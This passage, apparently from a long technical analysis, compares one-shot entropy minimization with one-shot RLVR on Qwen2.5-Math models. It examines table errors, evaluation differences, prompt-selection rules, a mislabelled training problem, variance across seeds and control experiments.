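| RLVR, four problems (labelled "1-shot" by Gao and colleagues) | 78.6 | 36.0 | 43.7 | 61.9 | 55.1 | 52.8 |
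| RLVR, 1,209 problems | 78.6 | 33.8 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 51.3 |

All four cells match the four-problem run, so the likeliest explanation is that someone copied the wrong line.

If the row is labelled correctly, one-shot EM looks about as good as one-shot RLVR but no better. It is ahead by 0.2 points (one problem) on MATH500 and behind by 0.7 on Minerva Math and 4.0 on OlympiadBench. Its mean is higher because it leads by 8.4 points, or three to four problems, on AMC23. Without AMC23, its mean would be 1.5 points lower than RLVR's.

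In the correct row, one-shot RLVR with the wind-pressure problem is 0.4 points ahead of EM on MATH500, and EM is ahead by 0.6 on OlympiadBench, 7.4 on Minerva Math and 10.0 on AMC23. The copying error therefore made Gao and colleagues' own method look worse against its closest rival. It also made EM's lead appear to come from AMC23 alone. The difference on Minerva Math is 20 problems out of 272, and each method's score there has a standard error of about 3 points.

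EM's lead on Minerva Math, however, depends heavily on which checkpoint of the RLVR model is used. Wang and colleagues report scores from the checkpoint with the best average across six tests. They also list the run's best score on each test, which for Minerva Math was 32.7% and cuts EM's lead to 2.6 points. Using the best scores on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, one-shot RLVR averages 50.8% across the three tests, against 51.3% for EM. The run's best AMC23 score was 61.9%, so EM would keep most of its lead there.

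### Differences in how the papers tested their models

The RLVR scores match Wang and colleagues' figures exactly, so the comparison sets one team's evaluation results against another's. Of the four maths benchmarks, AMC23 is the only one that both teams score by avg@8.

The untrained model's scores show how much the set-up can matter. The two papers report nearly the same scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three tests: 53.0% and 51.0% on MATH500, 11.0% in both papers on Minerva Math, and 17.2% and 18.2% on OlympiadBench. On AMC23, however, Gao and colleagues report 44.1% and Wang and colleagues report 35.3%. Numerical precision is an unlikely cause. It changed the smaller model's AMC23 score by several points, but only moved the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 35.3% to 36.6%. The difference could come from the prompt template, the sampling temperature, the limit on answer length or the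 grading code.

This gap of 8.8 points, for the same model with no training, is about as large as EM's lead on AMC23 over either RLVR run. One way to allow for it is to compare how much each method added to the starting score in its own paper:

| Gain in percentage points | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot EM | 25.8 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
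| One-shot RLVR, wind-pressure problem | 28.2 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 22.8 |
| RLVR, four problems | 27.6 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| RLVR, 1,209 problems | 27.6 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 27.2 | 25.3 |

By this measure, EM's advantage on AMC23 almost disappears. EM gains 1.2 points more than one-shot RLVR, and slightly less than RLVR with four problems or with 1,209. Its mean gain lies between those of one-problem and four-problem RLVR. Subtracting the starting scores is an imperfect correction, though. If the evaluation set-up mainly helped the untrained model finish its answers, it would help a trained model less, because that model already finishes them, and the gains would understate what EM achieved.

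Counting every problem equally also limits the influence of AMC23. If both teams used the same versions of the tests, with 675 problems in OlympiadBench, the four maths tests contain 1,487 problems. One-shot EM solves 52.9% of them, compared with 51.1% for one-shot RLVR, 54.5% for four-problem RLVR and 53.2% for RLVR with 1,209 problems. The difference of less than half a point between EM and the full RLVR set supports rough parity on this model, but not the stronger claim that EM does better.

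Both teams also chose which results to report after looking at test scores, which tends to inflate the reported scores. Wang and colleagues chose the best of up to 50 saved copies from each 1,000-step run. Gao and colleagues describe their results as peak performance, and their scores vary widely from seed to seed. The inflation could differ between the two teams, and a difference of two or three points would be enough to change the order of the methods. Both teams have released their code, so another team could train both kinds of model and score them with the same evaluation software.

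## How the single prompt is chosen

Gao and colleagues choose the training problem by how inconsistently the model answers it. For each candidate problem, the model samples k answers and a program checks which of them are correct. If c(i) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the share of correct answers, the variance is

(1/k) Σ (c(i) − p)² = p(1 − p).

The variance is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are correct. The rule selects the candidate with the highest variance. Gao and colleagues call p, the fraction of correct answers, "pass@k", although that term usually means the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

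The paper doesn't report k, the number of answers sampled per problem, or the variance of the chosen problem. If k is small, many problems in a large pool will tie for the highest variance. With eight answers, for example, the variance can take only five values. The choice also depends partly on luck, because the variance is highest when exactly four of the eight answers are correct. A problem that the model solves 30% of the time has a 14% chance of getting that score, while one that it solves half the time has only a 27% chance.

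### Labels in the selection

Calculating p requires a known answer or a set of test cases for every candidate, because the formula counts correct answers. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the candidates as an "unlabeled data pool". *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* calls the approach fully unsupervised in its abstract, which is true of the training steps but not of selection by the variance rule.

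Choosing the prompt can also take more computation than training on it. Sampling eight answers per candidate from a pool the size of Wang and colleagues', which had 1,209 candidates, would require 9,672 answers, about 15 times as many as the training run requires.

### Mixed results and token entropy

Gao and colleagues argue that a model that is always right or always wrong about a problem already has low entropy, so EM can improve little. Answers that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong suggest that the model spreads its probability over several lines of reasoning, and EM can then concentrate that probability on one of them, ideally a correct one. Gao and colleagues also say that prompts with high variance in correctness produce the largest entropy gradients in practice, but they give no measurements.

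This reasoning works better for RLVR, where p(1 − p) is exactly the variance of the reward. The EM loss ignores correctness, so the variance of correctness and the entropy can come apart:

- A model that gives a different wrong answer every time has zero variance but high entropy.
- A model that always gets the right answer, but words it differently each time, also has zero variance and plenty of entropy to reduce.
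- A model whose success depends on a single 50/50 choice has the maximum variance. If it is certain of the other 299 tokens in a 300-token answer, its mean entropy is only 0.0023.

If a single choice decides whether the answer is right and the model is split exactly 50/50 on it, entropy minimization wouldn't change that choice, because the entropy gradient is zero there. The gradient is strongest at about 82/18, where the variance in correctness, p(1 − p) for a pass rate of p, is only 0.15, compared with 0.25 at 50/50. Real answers depend on many choices, so variance and entropy may well rise together across a large pool of problems. Anyone with the model could check by computing the entropy gradient for each candidate prompt and comparing it with p(1 − p).

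### The wind-pressure problem

Gao and colleagues use a problem about wind pressure on a sail. The pressure P varies jointly as the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. The task is to find the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

The first set of figures gives 4 = k × 2 × 512, so k = 1/256. The second gives 32 = 4V³/256, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.70. But the answer supplied with the problem is 12.8, which would produce a pressure of about 32.8 pounds.

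Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model usually reached the cube root of 2,048 without a mistake, and then its answers diverged. It gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of cases, and 12.8 and 13 in 6.3% each. The rest included 4, 10.95, 12.6992 and 8∛4.

The variance therefore depends heavily on which answer the grader accepts:

| Accepted answer | Share correct | Variance |
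|---|---|---|
| 12.8, as supplied | 6.3% | 0.059 |
| 12.7 or 12.70 | 57.8% | 0.244 |

When responses are graded against the supplied answer, the problem looks too hard for the model and a poor choice under the rule, but its variance is close to the maximum if 12.7 is used instead. Accepting every equivalent form, including the exact answer 8∛4 and the closer approximation 12.6992, would raise the share marked correct somewhat above 57.8% and lower the variance below 0.244.

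Gao and colleagues give 12.8 as the solution and present the problem as one that meets their criterion, but they don't explain how they graded the answers. Their main experiments use the 7-billion-parameter model, which may have a different success rate.

Wang and colleagues used a different method to find the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RLVR on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, recorded the model's accuracy on each problem in every pass through the data, and ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied over time. The wind-pressure problem ranked first, so they named it π1.

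This "historical variance" differs from p(1 − p). If the model solved a problem half the time throughout training, p(1 − p) would be 0.25 but the historical variance would be zero. If it never solved the problem in the first half of training and always solved it in the second, the historical variance would be 0.25.

The wrong label, 12.8, may have helped the wind-pressure problem rank first. The model matches that label only about 6% of the time at the start, so its measured accuracy can rise a long way as it learns the expected answer. If accuracy jumped from 6% to 100% halfway through training, the historical variance would be 0.22. With 12.7 as the label, accuracy would start at about 58%, and a jump to 100% at the same point would give a variance of only 0.04.

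Gao and colleagues took the problem from NuminaMath, a large collection of maths problems with solutions, and Wang and colleagues took it from DeepScaleR. Gao and colleagues name the one-shot RLVR paper as one of their main inspirations, so they probably knew that this problem had already worked well for reinforcement learning. If that influenced their choice, the selection also drew on a training run with 1,209 labelled problems.

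### Choosing a prompt without known answers

One way to avoid labels is to measure how much the model's answers differ. The software would sample several answers, group those with the same final result, treat the most common result as correct and calculate p(1 − p) as before. For the wind-pressure problem this gives 0.244 whatever the label, so the label error would not have affected the score. But the most common result may be wrong, so this method could select a problem that the model usually gets wrong. Picking the problem whose answers differ most would also be a mistake, because it would favour problems so hard that every attempt gives a different result.

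Another option is mean token entropy, which is the EM loss before any training. It doesn't require extracting a final answer, so it would also work for tasks such as summarizing a text. But some prompts have high entropy because they allow many wordings, and training on one of these might mostly make the model's style more uniform.

Gao and colleagues do not report testing either substitute, and the August 2025 version of their paper does not compare one single prompt with another. EMPO, which rewards common meanings, filters its training cases by entropy but trains on many prompts.

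Training on 50 different problems with 16 seeds each would show whether the variance rule beats a random choice, and whether the choice of problem matters at all. This would be feasible, since it would take 800 runs, 6% of the number of models the team trained.

### Other single problems under reinforcement learning

The available comparisons of single problems use RLVR. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of their ranking. The scores below are each run's best on MATH500, where the untrained model scores 36.0%. The last two rows separate the bottom-ranked problems by whether the model could earn rewards on them.

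| Rank by historical variance | Problems | MATH500 scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | 8 | 64.0 to 74.4 | 68.4 |
| 605 and 606 | 2 | 71.8 and 64.4 | 68.1 |
| 1201 and 1209 | 2 | 71.4 and 72.2 | 71.8 |
| 1207 and 1208 | 2 | 54.0 and 45.0 | 49.5 |

Twelve of the 14 problems raised the score by 28 to 38 points. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong label and the other was too difficult. Among the 12 that worked, a problem's rank was a poor guide to how much it raised the score. Problem 1209, ranked last, raised it more than six of the eight problems near the top. Wang and colleagues say their criterion isn't necessarily the best way to choose a single example.

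Choosing a problem from the subject being tested didn't reliably help either. On the number-theory part of MATH500, the model scored 66.1% after training on one number-theory problem and 82.3% after training on one precalculus problem.

The ranking may be more useful for choosing a set of problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 16 highest-ranked problems gave an average score of 42.5% over six tests, compared with 40.2% for 16 random ones. But the comparison uses only one random set, and the wind-pressure problem alone also gave 40.2%.

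An experiment with a shortened version of the wind-pressure problem is more informative about the variance rule. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem to its last step, "Calculate ∛2048", where the model makes most of its mistakes. If the problem were useful because the model is uncertain about the result, the short version should have worked about as well, but it gave an average of 30.0%, against 35.0% for the full problem. They suggest that the earlier steps, such as finding k, produce more varied reasoning for training to work on. For EM, those steps would also supply most of the tokens in the loss.

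The wind-pressure problem helps even without training. When Wang and colleagues put it in the prompt as a worked example, with a solution Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written, the model's MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. The first of the Qwen team's standard examples raised it only to 54.0%. The problem may be unusually helpful to this model, but the two examples also differ in who wrote the solution, and a model may do better with solutions in its own style.

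Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tried to design a better problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, with GRPO and tested it on mathematics and other subjects ranging from physics to law. Their best problem is to calculate how many photons of a given wavelength it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. To find it, they had strong language models write about 500 problems combining physics, chemistry and biology. They then had another model list the mathematical skills each problem required, and chose the problem that required the widest range.

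Training on the DNA problem gave an average of 30.8% over eight subject areas, compared with 24.1% for the wind-pressure problem and 19.5% for about 8,000 problems from the MATH training set. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 38.6%, 34.5% and 35.8%, in the same order. The DNA problem's advantage was mostly outside mathematics. Training on it gave 71.4% on MATH500, within the range for most ordinary maths problems.

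The DNA problem's label also appears to be wrong. The expected answer is 2, but with the constants in the problem, two photons supply only 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and the 30 bonds need 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the correct answer is 3. As with the wind-pressure problem, a slightly wrong label didn't stop the model from improving on other problems.

Li and colleagues also trained on seven existing maths problems, one from each subject in the MATH collection. All seven scored the same on a measure of how closely a problem's rewards follow the average for the whole training set. Six of them led to MATH500 scores between 69.6% and 72.0%, but the geometry problem, about a stripe painted around a silo, led to 26.6%, far below the untrained model's 54.8%. This drop did not show up in the geometry-trained model's average over the eight subject areas, which was 23.8%, higher than the average after training on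 the MATH set.

These results don't carry over directly to EM. The mislabelled problem at rank 1207 was a poor choice for RLVR because the model couldn't earn rewards on it. EM doesn't need rewards, so the same problem might work well there, although the variance rule would reject it. Conversely, a problem that the model always solves in the same words would give EM almost nothing to train on, even if its subject matter were ideal.

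### One prompt or many under EM

Gao and colleagues did compare one prompt with many. The table gives mean scores over their six tests:

| Model | One-shot EM | Multi-prompt EM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.1 | 43.0 | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8 | 47.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 41.2 | +1.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 33.1 | 32.1 | +1.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 44.5 | 48.2 | −3.7 |

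One-shot EM has a higher mean score than multi-prompt EM for four of the five models, but its lead is large only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its lead on Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B depends entirely on AMC23, without which multi-prompt EM would be ahead by 1.2 points. On SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, multi-prompt EM did better on all six tests. It also did better on the programming test, MBPP, for all five models, so training on a single algebra problem may be a disadvantage for code.

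Gao and colleagues also cite more stable prompt and answer lengths to support their explanation that one prompt makes training steadier, but prompt length can hardly vary when there is only one prompt. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the SimpleRL-Zoo results, unless training on one prompt was less steady there.

Another possibility is that training on one prompt has a stronger effect in the same number of steps. Different prompts push the weights in partly different directions, so some of their updates cancel out. Repeated updates on one prompt should point in more similar directions and so move the model further. That would help a model that benefits from lower entropy and harm one that doesn't. The scores fit this explanation fairly well. For every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one-shot EM changed the mean score in the same direction as multi-prompt EM, but by more.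 If so, a higher learning rate or more steps should let multi-prompt EM match one-shot EM on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The comparison may also be biased towards one-shot EM. The one-shot scores are peak scores, and Gao and colleagues don't specify how many prompts, steps or seeds they used for the multi-prompt scores. If they compared the best of many one-shot runs with an ordinary multi-prompt run, part of the 8.1-point lead would come from that selection. The comparison also changes both the number of prompts and which prompts are used. Separate one-shot runs on each problem in the multi-prompt set would show whether training on one problem is better in general, or whether the wind-pressure problem happens to be a good one.

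## Repeated runs: seeds, stopping point and settings

Gao and colleagues ran each experiment with at least 16 seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). They trained 13,440 models, enough for 840 combinations of settings at 16 seeds each. They report that average benchmark scores can differ by up to a factor of two between runs with identical settings, and they call for research to make entropy minimization less random.

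### How far apart the runs end up

Every run of one-shot EM starts from the same weights and the same problem, so differences between seeds must come almost entirely from which answers the model samples. Training on the first batch of answers changes the weights, and the updated model then generates the next batch, so small differences can grow from step to step.

With avg@8, randomness at test time gives the mean of the four maths tests a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, which is far too small to explain a factor of two. Some runs therefore produce much better models than others, at least on these test problems.

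Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reported mean score on the four maths tests rises from 31.3% to 56.0% after one-shot EM. If 56.0% is the best of 16 runs and the worst run scored half as much, the worst run scored 28.0%, which is lower than before training. The same calculation on all six tests gives 25.6% for the worst run, compared with 29.2% before training.

Sixteen draws from a normal distribution span about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so a range from 28% to 56% would imply a standard deviation of about 8 points around a mean of 42%. About one run in eleven would then leave the model worse than before training. This is a rough, pessimistic estimate, because a twofold difference between runs is the largest that Gao and colleagues mention and may not apply to their final settings.

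The scores may not follow a normal distribution. Fifteen similar runs and one failure could also produce a factor of two. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports scores in two clusters on a different task. In its hardest setting, about 40% of runs scored around 0.09 and the other 60% around 0.80. The evidence for two clusters is only suggestive, since it comes from ten seeds and the statistical test gave p = 0.07. If EM behaves like this, a user needs to know how often runs fail and can't learn that from the mean or the best score.

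The same paper estimates that five or fewer seeds are enough to show that its training beats the base model, but that telling two noisy settings apart takes about 46. By a similar calculation, if EM scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, a comparison with 16 seeds per setting would reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Sixteen seeds are therefore enough to show that EM improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B on average, but not to determine which of two similar learning rates is better.

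### The peak at about ten steps

Gao and colleagues found that the average test score peaks at about step 10 and then declines while the loss keeps falling. They attribute the decline to over-confidence, in which the model amplifies its own biases and its token distributions may become too narrow. They conclude that entropy minimization mainly reshapes the model's distribution and does most of this within a few steps.

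The entropy gradient may explain why the benefit runs out. Early in training, sharpening removes unlikely tokens that would sometimes have led to a wrong answer. Much of the remaining uncertainty may be about wording, or about choices where the model has no reliable preference. Reducing this uncertainty lowers the loss without making the answer more likely to be correct, and the updates still change weights that the model uses for other problems.

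The size of the updates may also contribute. Gao and colleagues keep the learning rate constant. If they used Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, the updates would not shrink in proportion to the gradient, because Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. The model could then keep changing almost as quickly after training had stopped helping.

The curve based on 16 runs peaks at step 10, but individual runs may peak earlier or later, so always stopping at step 10 may miss a run's best point. The loss doesn't help to find that point, because it falls both before and after the peak.

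Related methods also improve a model at first and then damage it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with rewards from the model itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. Scores rose and then fell with every method, and only the timing of the collapse differed. According to the paper, that timing depends on the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, rather than on engineering choices. The researchers propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), all the unsupervised methods eventually collapsed, so the researchers stopped training early. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, got worse from the start, so stopping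 early would not have helped.

If one-shot EM depends on the model in the same way, ten steps may be right for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and wrong for another model. The abstract of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* gives a similar figure for a newly pretrained model, which is some evidence that the number isn't specific to Qwen. The abstract doesn't explain how the team chose that figure.

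EM's decline is surprising in one respect, because He and colleagues found that small training sets prevent collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites their finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently went wrong with 512 or more, so training on one problem should be safest.

Ding's explanation for the thresholds concerns majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the most common one. Each problem pushes the model towards that problem's majority answer, but the problems share parameters. A shared preference, such as a bias towards a particular number, receives the training signal from all N problems, while the parameters specific to one problem receive only 1/N of it. With enough problems, the shared preference can grow until the model gives the same answer to everything. In Ding's mathematical model, training on one problem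 alone moves the answers to the majority answer and then stops, because there is almost nothing left to change once the answers are unanimous.

Token entropy has no such stopping point, because uncertainty about wording remains. The same weights produce the hundreds of token choices in a written solution, so a single prompt may behave more like a large set of small problems. Ding's analysis covers only final answers, so this remains a conjecture.

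### Learning rate and training temperature

Gao and colleagues compared learning rates by average score at step 10, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ had clearly the highest. They explain that a larger rate may quickly make the model severely over-confident, while a smaller one slows training.

The comparison stops at step 10, which puts small learning rates at a disadvantage. A run at 2 × 10⁻⁶ has changed the weights much less by then and might reach the same quality after 100 steps. If so, it would be easier to stop at the right moment because each step would change less, and it would still take little compute compared with a full run of one-shot RLVR. A fairer sweep would compare each learning rate at its own best step, chosen using problems that aren't in the test sets.

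The average score across seeds generally rose with training temperature, whereas the highest score rose only up to a temperature of about 0.5 and then fell. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred models trained at 0.5 for their final results. Above 0.5, the gap between the best and average scores must have narrowed.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice of temperature. Suppose scores have a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 8 points at a temperature of 0.5, and a mean of 46% and a standard deviation of 4 points at a higher temperature. A user who trains one model should expect to score 4 points more at the higher temperature. But a user who trains 16 models and can identify the best should expect that model to score about 56% at 0.5 and 53% at the higher temperature, so the recommended setting of 0.5 suits this user better.

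Low temperatures may make results vary more between runs because the sampled answers are less varied. If nearly all the answers in a batch follow the same line of reasoning, the run depends heavily on which line that is. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes a similar effect in a different task, where a model trains partly on its own generated text. At a generation temperature of 0.7, the mean score was 21.2 with a standard deviation of 7.9, and at 1.5 it was 20.8 with a standard deviation of 2.1. The three low-temperature runs scored 30.3, 16.2 and 17.1, so anyone who saw only the first would have reported a large improvement that didn't exist. With only three seeds per setting, however, a difference in spread this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the scores are normally distributed.

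### Whether the headline is a best run or an average

Gao and colleagues' main results table has one score per test and no measure of spread. They describe the scores as "peak performance" but don't specify whether this means the mean over seeds at the best step, the best seed at step 10, or the best checkpoint of the best seed. They write that all their conclusions rest on at least 16 repeated experiments, so the table could show averages.

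The choice of temperature suggests instead that the table shows the best run. Gao and colleagues preferred 0.5 because the maximum score peaked there, which makes sense if they intended to report the best run. The size of the spread is further evidence. If 56.0% were the mean of runs scattered evenly over a factor of two, they would range from about 37% to 75%, and the top run would beat Prime-Zero-7B, the strongest of the reinforcement-learning models in the table, by 19 points. Gao and colleagues would surely have mentioned such a result. A mean of 56.0% is still possible if the spread was much smaller at the final settings, or if it came from one or two failed runs. The table most likely shows the best run or something close to it, but the paper doesn't give enough information to be sure.

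The distinction matters because the best of several runs is higher than the average even if every run uses the same method. For normally distributed scores, the expected difference depends on the number of runs and the standard deviation:

| Runs | Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 3 | In points, if it is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
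| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.3 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

If the standard deviation is 8 points, the pessimistic estimate, a best score of 56% implies a typical score of about 42%. One-shot EM would then usually add about 11 points to the four-test mean rather than 24.7. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the typical gain would be about 19. Either gain would be impressive for ten steps on one problem, but neither would match reinforcement learning on this model.

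Selection alone can't explain the whole improvement. If EM had no effect on average, scores would need a standard deviation of 14 points for the best of 16 runs to reach 56.0%. They would then range from about 7% to 56%, which is far more than a factor of two. Gao and colleagues' training curve also rises to its peak before it falls. The evidence that EM improves this model on average is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the headline gain.

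Choosing the settings by test score as well would inflate the result further, by an amount that depends on what the team compared. Suppose six temperatures are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The mean of 16 runs at each temperature then has a standard error of 2 points, so the best of the six means would be about 2.5 points too high. The best single run out of all 96 would be about 20 points above average. Gao and colleagues don't mention a separate validation set, and the figures they used to choose the step, learning rate and temperature all show benchmark performance.

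A model selected this way scores well partly because it suits these particular problems, so its score would probably drop on new ones. The effect should be strongest on AMC23, the smallest test. Choosing the run with the highest mean favours runs that happened to do well there. This may help explain why one-shot EM has its clearest lead over models trained with reinforcement learning on AMC23.

Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each RLVR run. This probably inflates scores less than choosing the best seed does, because checkpoints from a single run resemble one another, so 50 of them offer far fewer independent chances at a high score than 50 separate runs. The two papers don't contain enough information to correct for the difference. A fair comparison would train both methods with the same number of seeds, fix the stopping step in advance and report the mean.

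*LODESTAR* (2026) follows this practice for a method that selects answers to questions by their entropy. It reports the mean of three training runs, each at the last of its 300 steps, and lists the individual results. The mean F1 score, which measures how well answers match the references, was 0.534 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The gain over plain entropy selection was 0.019, several times the standard deviation.

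### Ways to make EM more reliable

Gao and colleagues leave stabilization to future work and suggest stopping rules or a learning rate that adapts during training. Their results already favor a higher training temperature for anyone who plans to train only one model. Sampling more answers per step should also help, because averaging over them makes the updates less dependent on chance. Neither change would prevent over-confidence if training went on too long.

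Picking the best of several trained models requires some problems with known answers, but not many. If the runs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, always identifying the best of 16 would gain about 14 points over an average run. Choosing the run with the highest accuracy on 200 labelled problems similar to the tests would gain about 13 points, and using 50 problems would gain about 11.

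Deciding when to stop training or which run to keep is harder without labels. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press et al., 2024) estimated image classifiers' accuracy from how their internal representations of the images changed during entropy minimization. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points. If a similar method worked on language models, it might identify EM runs that have failed badly, but an error of that size is too large for choosing between good ones.

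A third option is EM-INF, a method from Agarwal and colleagues that adjusts the logits instead of the weights. It avoids both problems because it has no training seed or stopping step, but the user still has to choose how strongly to lower the entropy.

### Independent reruns

No one appears to have published an independent rerun of Gao and colleagues' released code. A rerun would be inexpensive, and even 16 runs at the recommended settings, all scored at step 10, would show what a typical run achieves. The benchmark-tracking site Wizwand lists results for the method that are not in Gao and colleagues' paper: 18.1% on AIME 2024 and 32.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Someone else may have tested the method, but the listing omits the base model and the number of seeds, so it can't serve as a replication.

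The closest thing to a replication is of the other paper, by Wang and colleagues. In the blog post *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang reran their code with only its entropy term, which raises entropy. The MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 39.8% to a best of 63.8% at step 60, and Tianle Wang describes both figures as exact matches for the published ones. The published score for that experiment must then also come from the best checkpoint.

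Such close agreement suggests that the rerun used much the same random choices as the original. Training can be exactly repeatable. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* reports that its outlying run gave the same score when repeated three weeks later with the same seed. A match like this confirms that the code produces the published number, but runs with new seeds are needed to find out how often it does.

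## Control experiments: raising entropy, wrong answers and answer format

One-shot EM improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B on average, but that doesn't prove that lower entropy is the reason. Ten weight updates of another kind might also have helped. Most of the evidence on this question comes from work on RLVR, where researchers have raised entropy, trained models on wrong answers, and given rewards for format alone or at random.

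### Training in the opposite direction

Wang and colleagues trained three models on the wind-pressure problem with the entropy term as the whole loss. This term raises entropy, the opposite of EM, and no answer earned a reward. All three models still improved over the first few steps:

| Model | Steps | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | Six-test mean before | Six-test mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
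| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 36.0 | 63.4 | 17.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 51.0 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 17.5 | 19.5 |

The improvement doesn't last. As training continues, entropy grows until the model writes random text, and its test scores soon drop to zero.

The experiment also serves as a control for Gao and colleagues' method. If the gain from EM depended entirely on lowering entropy, raising it should have hurt the models from the start. The sizes of the gains, however, are very different:

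| Gain in percentage points | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering entropy (one-shot EM), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.8 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
| Raising entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Raising entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.4 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |

On the same model and problem, lowering entropy gave nearly six times the gain of raising it. The EM scores probably come from the best of many runs, but even the typical gain, estimated at 11 to 19 points from the spread between seeds, is well above the 4.3 points from raising entropy. On the smaller model, raising entropy added 27.4 points on MATH500, which is similar to EM's gain, but it fell short of EM on the other three tests, adding only about 5 points on each.

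The two 7-billion-parameter runs also differ in how far they moved the weights. Wang and colleagues made eight updates per step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so four steps could move a weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁵ if they used Adam. Ten updates by Gao and colleagues could move it by 2 × 10⁻⁴, about six times as far. Longer training would not necessarily have closed the gap, since raising entropy eventually destroys the model's output. But the runs differ in both the direction and the size of their updates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of direction.

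### Training on a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues also changed the label of the wind-pressure problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the full GRPO loss, including the term that raises entropy, and recorded the best score on each test:

| Label | Does the model learn to give it? | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (as supplied) | Yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4 | 17.9 |
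| 929725 (wrong, unguessable) | No | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| 4 (wrong, guessable) | Yes | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| No reward term | – | 65.4 | 7.1 |

The run that rewards the answer 929725 is effectively another entropy-raising run. The model never guesses that number, so it never earns a reward, and only the entropy term, the KL penalty and weight decay affect the weights. Those three terms gave 65.4% when Wang and colleagues removed the reward term, so this run's 64.4% is about as expected.

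The label 4 does more damage because the untrained model sometimes gives that answer, so training can reinforce whatever faulty reasoning leads to it. At its best checkpoint, the model still scored 21 points higher than before training, although that checkpoint may date from before it settled on 4.

EM uses no label, but sharpening the model's distribution should generally favour the answer it already gives most often. For the small model on this problem, that answer is 12.7, so the run with the correct label is the closest comparison to EM. If the model's most common answer were wrong, the run with the label 4 would be a better comparison, and its result suggests a smaller gain rather than a loss.

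Errors in a larger training set have a similarly limited effect. With random errors in 60% of the 1,209 labels, the small model averaged 34.6% over six tests, compared with 35.9% with the original labels. With errors in 90%, it still averaged 31.2%. Much of the gain from RLVR must therefore come from something other than learning which answers are correct.

### How much of the gain is format

Base models often lose marks by repeating themselves until they reach the length limit, or by leaving out the boxed answer the prompt requires. Wang and colleagues found that up to about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses to MATH500 and 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's ended in repetition, but only about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's did.

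To measure how much format alone matters, they trained the small model on the wind-pressure problem with a format reward, which is 1 whenever the grader can read a final answer, right or wrong:

| Reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Six-test mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |

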